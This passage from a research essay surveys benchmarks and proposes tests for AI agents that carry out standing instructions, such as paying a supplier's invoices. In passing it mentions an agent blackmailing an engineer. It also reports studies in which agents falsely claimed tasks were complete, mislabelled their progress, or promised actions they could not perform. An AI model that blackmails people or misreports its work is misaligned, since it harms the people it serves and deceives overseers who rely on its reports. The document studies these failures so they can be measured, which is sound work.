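The analogy is only partly convincing. An agent that blackmails an engineer knew the relevant facts and chose badly, whereas one that pays for cancelled paper may have overlooked an email. Explaining why cancellations matter won't help it find the email, so practice on simulated months seems better suited to that problem. Reasons should help more with the $4,000 invoice, where the agent has noticed everything and has to judge what the person who gave the instruction would want. Kutasov and colleagues found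 that combining examples with principles worked best, and that seems the sensible choice here too.

The advice format would be easy to adapt. In one conversation, an employee might ask whether to pay an unusually large bill while the owner is on a flight, and the model would explain what the owner probably meant by the instruction, how much harm a mistake would do and whether the decision can wait. In some conversations, the model should advise following the instruction exactly. Otherwise, a model that has learned to look for the purpose behind every instruction might start finding reasons not to pay ordinary bills.

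## Testing how agents interpret standing instructions

Current benchmarks leave out much of what makes standing instructions difficult. In Liu and Gabriel's PM-Bench, the agent receives text announcing every cancellation and change of plan. TriggerBench, from Zhang and colleagues, scores reminders in a conversation, where a mistake does little harm. Neither includes a case where the person who gave the instruction changes supplier without telling the agent, or where an invoice fits the instruction's wording but not its purpose.

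*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday use, with 100 monitoring tasks in imitation web apps, such as watching a jobs page and applying for any role that mentions a certain skill. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of these with a tool that checked each change to the page against the condition, but only 70% with a simple timer. With the timer, it sometimes stopped early even though it reported that nothing had happened yet.

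However, the researchers removed ambiguous cases. One task asked for an alert if anyone mentioned a failure in payment processing, and some of the background messages described a broken checkout page, which might or might not count. The researchers considered this ambiguity out of scope and replaced the messages. Real inboxes contain many such messages, and how an agent handles them is a large part of how it interprets the instruction.

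### Changes that nobody announces

Several 2026 tests do include silent changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 400 cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who lived in Seattle later mentions getting power and water connected at a new place in Portland. In cases like this, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 92% of the time when asked whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the user made a request as if it did. The 30% fell to 14% when the change was less direct, as when a broken leg means that someone no longer cycles to work.

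The requests that take an old fact for granted are the closest to a standing instruction. "Pay Acme's invoices" assumes that the person who gave the instruction still buys from Acme, and the agent receives that assumption again each time the instruction is triggered.

An agent may also fail to look for the change. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes and let them check the sources of only two. One note warned against repeating a discount that had lost customers. In half of the trials, a newer record withdrew the warning, but the agents could discover this only by checking that note, because the first prompt was the same either way. They followed the outdated warning in 77% of those trials. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on that note, decisions that fitted the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

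So the agents could use the correction once they had it. A test should record what the agent looked at as well as what it decided. If the agent pays Acme after the contract has ended, the developer needs to know whether it never opened the cancellation email or opened it and paid anyway.

The software that stores instructions can cause the same mistake. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first, though one did so only after a change to its default settings. In 43.1% of trials, agents using these two systems took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records lowered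 it to zero. A model that does well when given only current instructions may therefore do badly in a product whose memory returns old ones, so developers have to test the model and the memory system together.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026) is the broadest of these tests. Its 200 tasks, such as planning a family trip or handling a rental dispute, typically cover about a month of simulated time. They contain 1,483 unannounced changes, including delayed flights and phishing emails. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 32.5 out of 100. It passed 52% of the checks on its conduct in the first third of a task and 38% in the last third. But these tasks are projects that end, so a low score on a renovation is weak evidence about whether an agent would pay the same invoice twice.

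Cases that fit the wording but not the purpose are rarer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives software agents vague instructions, where a wrong guess might delete the wrong branch of a project, and scores whether the agent asks or guesses. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to decide which customer records a company could use for marketing. When its prompt stated the purpose, it left out records with missing or unconfirmed consent, and the paper reports that stating the purpose was decisive. Testers could check whether this also holds for standing instructions by running each case with and without the reason for the instruction.

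### A matched set for the Acme instruction

None of these tests uses a single standing instruction to cover all the main kinds of trouble, so the design below is proposed to do that. In the ordinary case, the giver tells the agent in January to pay Acme's invoices and saves Acme's bank account details, and an email arrives in June. Each of the other cases changes the ordinary one as little as possible.

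| Case | What differs from the ordinary case | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing: it is a $400 invoice for June's toner | Pay and report it |
| Near miss | The document is a quotation for toner that nobody has ordered | Don't pay or ask |
| Duplicate | The agent's records show that it paid this invoice last week | Don't pay or ask |
| Unforeseen case | The invoice is for $4,000, for a year's toner | Prepare the payment and ask |
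| Silent change | The giver's sent mail includes an email ending the contract on 31 May | Hold the payment and ask |
| Forged trigger | The invoice comes from an intruder in Acme's mailbox and names a new bank account | Hold the payment and ask the giver in the app |

The email is identical in the ordinary, duplicate and silent-change cases. An agent that reads only the email will treat all three alike, so it can't get all three right.

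An agent should get credit for a set only if it gets all six cases right. If testers scored each case separately, an agent that asked about every email would get three of the six right, and one that ignored every email would get two. Whole-set scoring is demanding, since an agent that was right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would complete only 53% of sets ($0.9^6$).

The near miss needs careful design. *HALO* (2026), a benchmark for agents that offer help, requires scenario designers to contrast each trigger with its closest alternative and to redesign the scenario if the two differ only in wording. Similarly, the quotation here concerns toner that nobody has ordered, so an agent can't pass just by searching for the word "quotation".

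Some sets should include a harmless change, such as an email cancelling the giver's paper deliveries but not the toner. An agent that holds every payment after seeing the word "cancel" would fail these. Others should include the usual bill from a new address, which fits the instruction's purpose but not its wording. As in training, a second instruction about a smoke alarm would catch agents that have learned only to wait and ask.

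### Six scores instead of one

The agent's mistakes have different causes and costs, so testers should report them separately.

| Score | What testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Due bills that the agent neither paid nor asked about | All due bills |
| False alarms | Payments for quotations, to forged accounts, or for unforeseen cases without asking | All such cases |
| Duplicates | Second payments of the same debt | All repeated invoices |
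| Stale firings | Payments after the reason for them has gone | All cases with such a change |
| Needless questions | Questions that the agent could have settled from its own records | All cases with a clear answer |
| Honest reporting | Reports that match the payment log | All reports |

A combined score such as Set-F1 can hide large differences in harm. Suppose a test has 20 due payments. Agents A and B each make 18 of them, miss two and make two payments that weren't due. Both score

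$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2 \times 18}{2 \times 18 + 2 + 2} = 0.90$$

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed bills, with a $50 late fee each | $100 | $100 |
| First wrong payment | Pays one $400 invoice twice; Acme refunds it after $10 worth of trouble | Sends $400 to a forged account and loses it |
| Second wrong payment | Pays $400 after the contract ended; Acme refunds it after $10 worth of trouble | Pays $4,000 for unwanted supplies, at a total cost of $5,000 |
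| Total harm | $120 | $5,500 |

Agent B does about 46 times as much harm. The formula also leaves out cases where the agent was right not to act, so Agent A would score 0.90 whether it had correctly left five misleading emails alone or five hundred.

Weighting serious mistakes more heavily helps, but a total score can still hide them. VibeLifeBench gives its largest weights to safety checks. It also weights checks on lasting limits and final results more heavily than checks on individual stages, but only about one and a half times as heavily on average. Someone choosing an agent to handle payments would learn more from the number of payments it made to forged accounts than from any total score.

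### Right answers when people disagree

The expected response to the $4,000 invoice is a judgement, and other people might judge it differently. Benchmark designers often drop such cases, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the ones that most need testing.

A better source is the person who gave the instruction. Testers could recruit people to write instructions for their own bills and collect answers in three steps:

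1. When they write the instruction, the givers record their reason for it. The testers keep this from the agent in half of the runs.
2. When the case comes up, the givers see the facts available to the agent and choose between paying, holding and asking. They don't yet know how things turned out.
3. A few weeks later, once they know the outcome, they answer again.

Testers should score the agent against the second answer, because people who have just lost $4,000 will tend to say that the agent should obviously have asked. Testers can still use the third answer to check the case. If a giver changes their mind because the second question left out something important, the testers need to fix the case. If many givers change their minds without learning new facts, the case has no settled answer, and the testers should report it separately.

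People other than the giver should answer too, since their answers show what an agent could reasonably infer without knowing the giver. If nine out of ten strangers would hold the payment but the giver would pay it, an agent with no access to the giver's reason shouldn't lose marks for asking.

The testers should then report agreement for each kind of case. A single figure can mislead because most invoices are easy. If two people each said "pay" to a random 95% of invoices, they would agree on about 90% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

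$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two people answering at random would have a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement score, of about zero. If kappa were high for duplicates and low for unforeseen cases, developers could set the rules for duplicates in software but should leave decisions about unforeseen cases to whoever gave the instruction.

### Looking for what the agent left undone

Misses are the hardest errors to find, since they often leave no log. Guard models, which monitor other agents, mostly look for forbidden actions. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models could also find unfulfilled obligations, which they define as safety-critical actions that an agent should have taken but didn't. For example, an agent might use a secret key correctly but then fail to delete it.

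The benchmark has 240 records of coding agents at work. Half contain obligations that the agent left undone, an average of 2.83 per record, and the other half come from the same tasks but contain none. Two experienced engineers reviewed the labels. They agreed on the complete list of obligations in 82.2% of cases before discussing them, and they discarded cases that remained ambiguous.

| Model | Share of obligations found | Complete list exactly right | Clean records correctly passed |
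|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Best existing guard model (Qwen3Guard) | 5.6% | 0.8% | 83.3% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 21.7% | 89.2% |

The researchers trained ObligationGuard, a small model, on 40,000 synthetic examples. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those examples, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged whether answers matched the labels, so ObligationGuard may partly have learned what that model treats as an obligation. A separate experiment provides better evidence because its safety tests didn't depend on those labels. A coding agent produced working and safe solutions to 12 of 186 tasks on its own, 15 when given a general reminder to check for safety problems, and 28 when given a list of obligations from ObligationGuard.

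Five general-purpose models found an average of 43% of the obligations when the agent took at most four actions after the first obligation arose, but 25% when it took more than sixteen. This drop is discouraging for an instruction given in January. A guard for the Acme instruction would also have to look beyond the record of a single run and compare the list of instructions with the inbox and the payment log, perhaps once a day.

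### Checking the agent's reports

An agent's own account of its progress is a poor substitute for such a check. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle simulated telecom support cases and end every message to the customer with a label that showed whether they needed information, were ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. The researchers determined the correct label by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the system and reading its state, so the result didn't depend on the agent's claims.

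Of the eleven models that handled the full set of cases, four usually left the label out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before acting and almost 90% after finishing, but only 6–12% of the time in between. Once the researchers removed some formatting that had hidden its labels, GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end.

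The models that did worst in the middle of a task mostly erred there by choosing the label for an earlier stage. A payment agent that made this mistake might pay Acme again on the next run, as it might after a crash.

A second experiment used scripted tasks with the correct report fixed in advance. When the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the rate of false claims that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. They made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A test of the Acme instruction could recreate these conditions by disconnecting the bank halfway through a payment and assigning the rest of the task to the giver's accountant. The agent should report that the bill is still unpaid.

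The agent's initial promise to follow an instruction needs testing too. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their software doesn't let them do. An assistant that can't run after a chat closes might still reply, "Sure, I'll pay those as they come in." Testers can catch this by closing the chat, sending an invoice, and checking whether the assistant pays it.

### Replay, trial runs and new models

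Invented cases can't reproduce the clutter of a real inbox, so developers should also replay real logs, with the owner's permission. The agent goes through last year's email in order, with payments switched off, and the testers compare its decisions with what the person who gave the instruction did. At each step, the testers have to hide everything that happened later. If the bank statement already shows the March payment, the agent could conclude that the bill needs no action, leaving that decision untested.

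A replay also doesn't change with the agent's actions. If the agent would have paid Acme in March, the reminder that Acme sent in April no longer makes sense. If the agent asks a question, nobody in the log will answer it. Testers can limit these problems by scoring one decision at a time and then returning the agent to the real history.

The bigger limitation is the number of cases. If an agent handles $n$ independent cases without a mistake, its true error rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as

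$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent handles a year of monthly invoices without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 22%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. One person's log will rarely contain a forged invoice, so testers should add cases from the matched sets to the real email.

A trial run uses live email but has no real effects. The agent should connect to a mock bank that returns normal confirmations, much like the 22 mock services in VibeLifeBench. Telling the agent not to pay would be a weaker safeguard because the agent could ignore it, and it would also change the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. After a month, the person who gave the instruction can review what the agent would have done before it can spend any money.

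Testers should run each case several times. VibeLifeBench ran every task three times, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 41.2 on its best attempts and 23.8 on its worst.

A new model needs the full test, including the cases that the old model handled well. Someone who replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra and retested only its reports from the middle of tasks would see a huge improvement but miss the new weakness at the end of tasks. Price and reputation are also poor guides. Of the nine models that Shen and colleagues tested, those with the lowest and highest rates of unsafe action (15% and 60%) were both in the cheaper, faster group.

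A new model's average score can rise even if it makes mistakes the old model didn't. If it fixes 18 of 200 cases and breaks 12, its average rises by three percentage points. Someone whose instruction depends on one of those 12 cases would be better off with the old model, or with a firm limit in software that prevents the new mistake.
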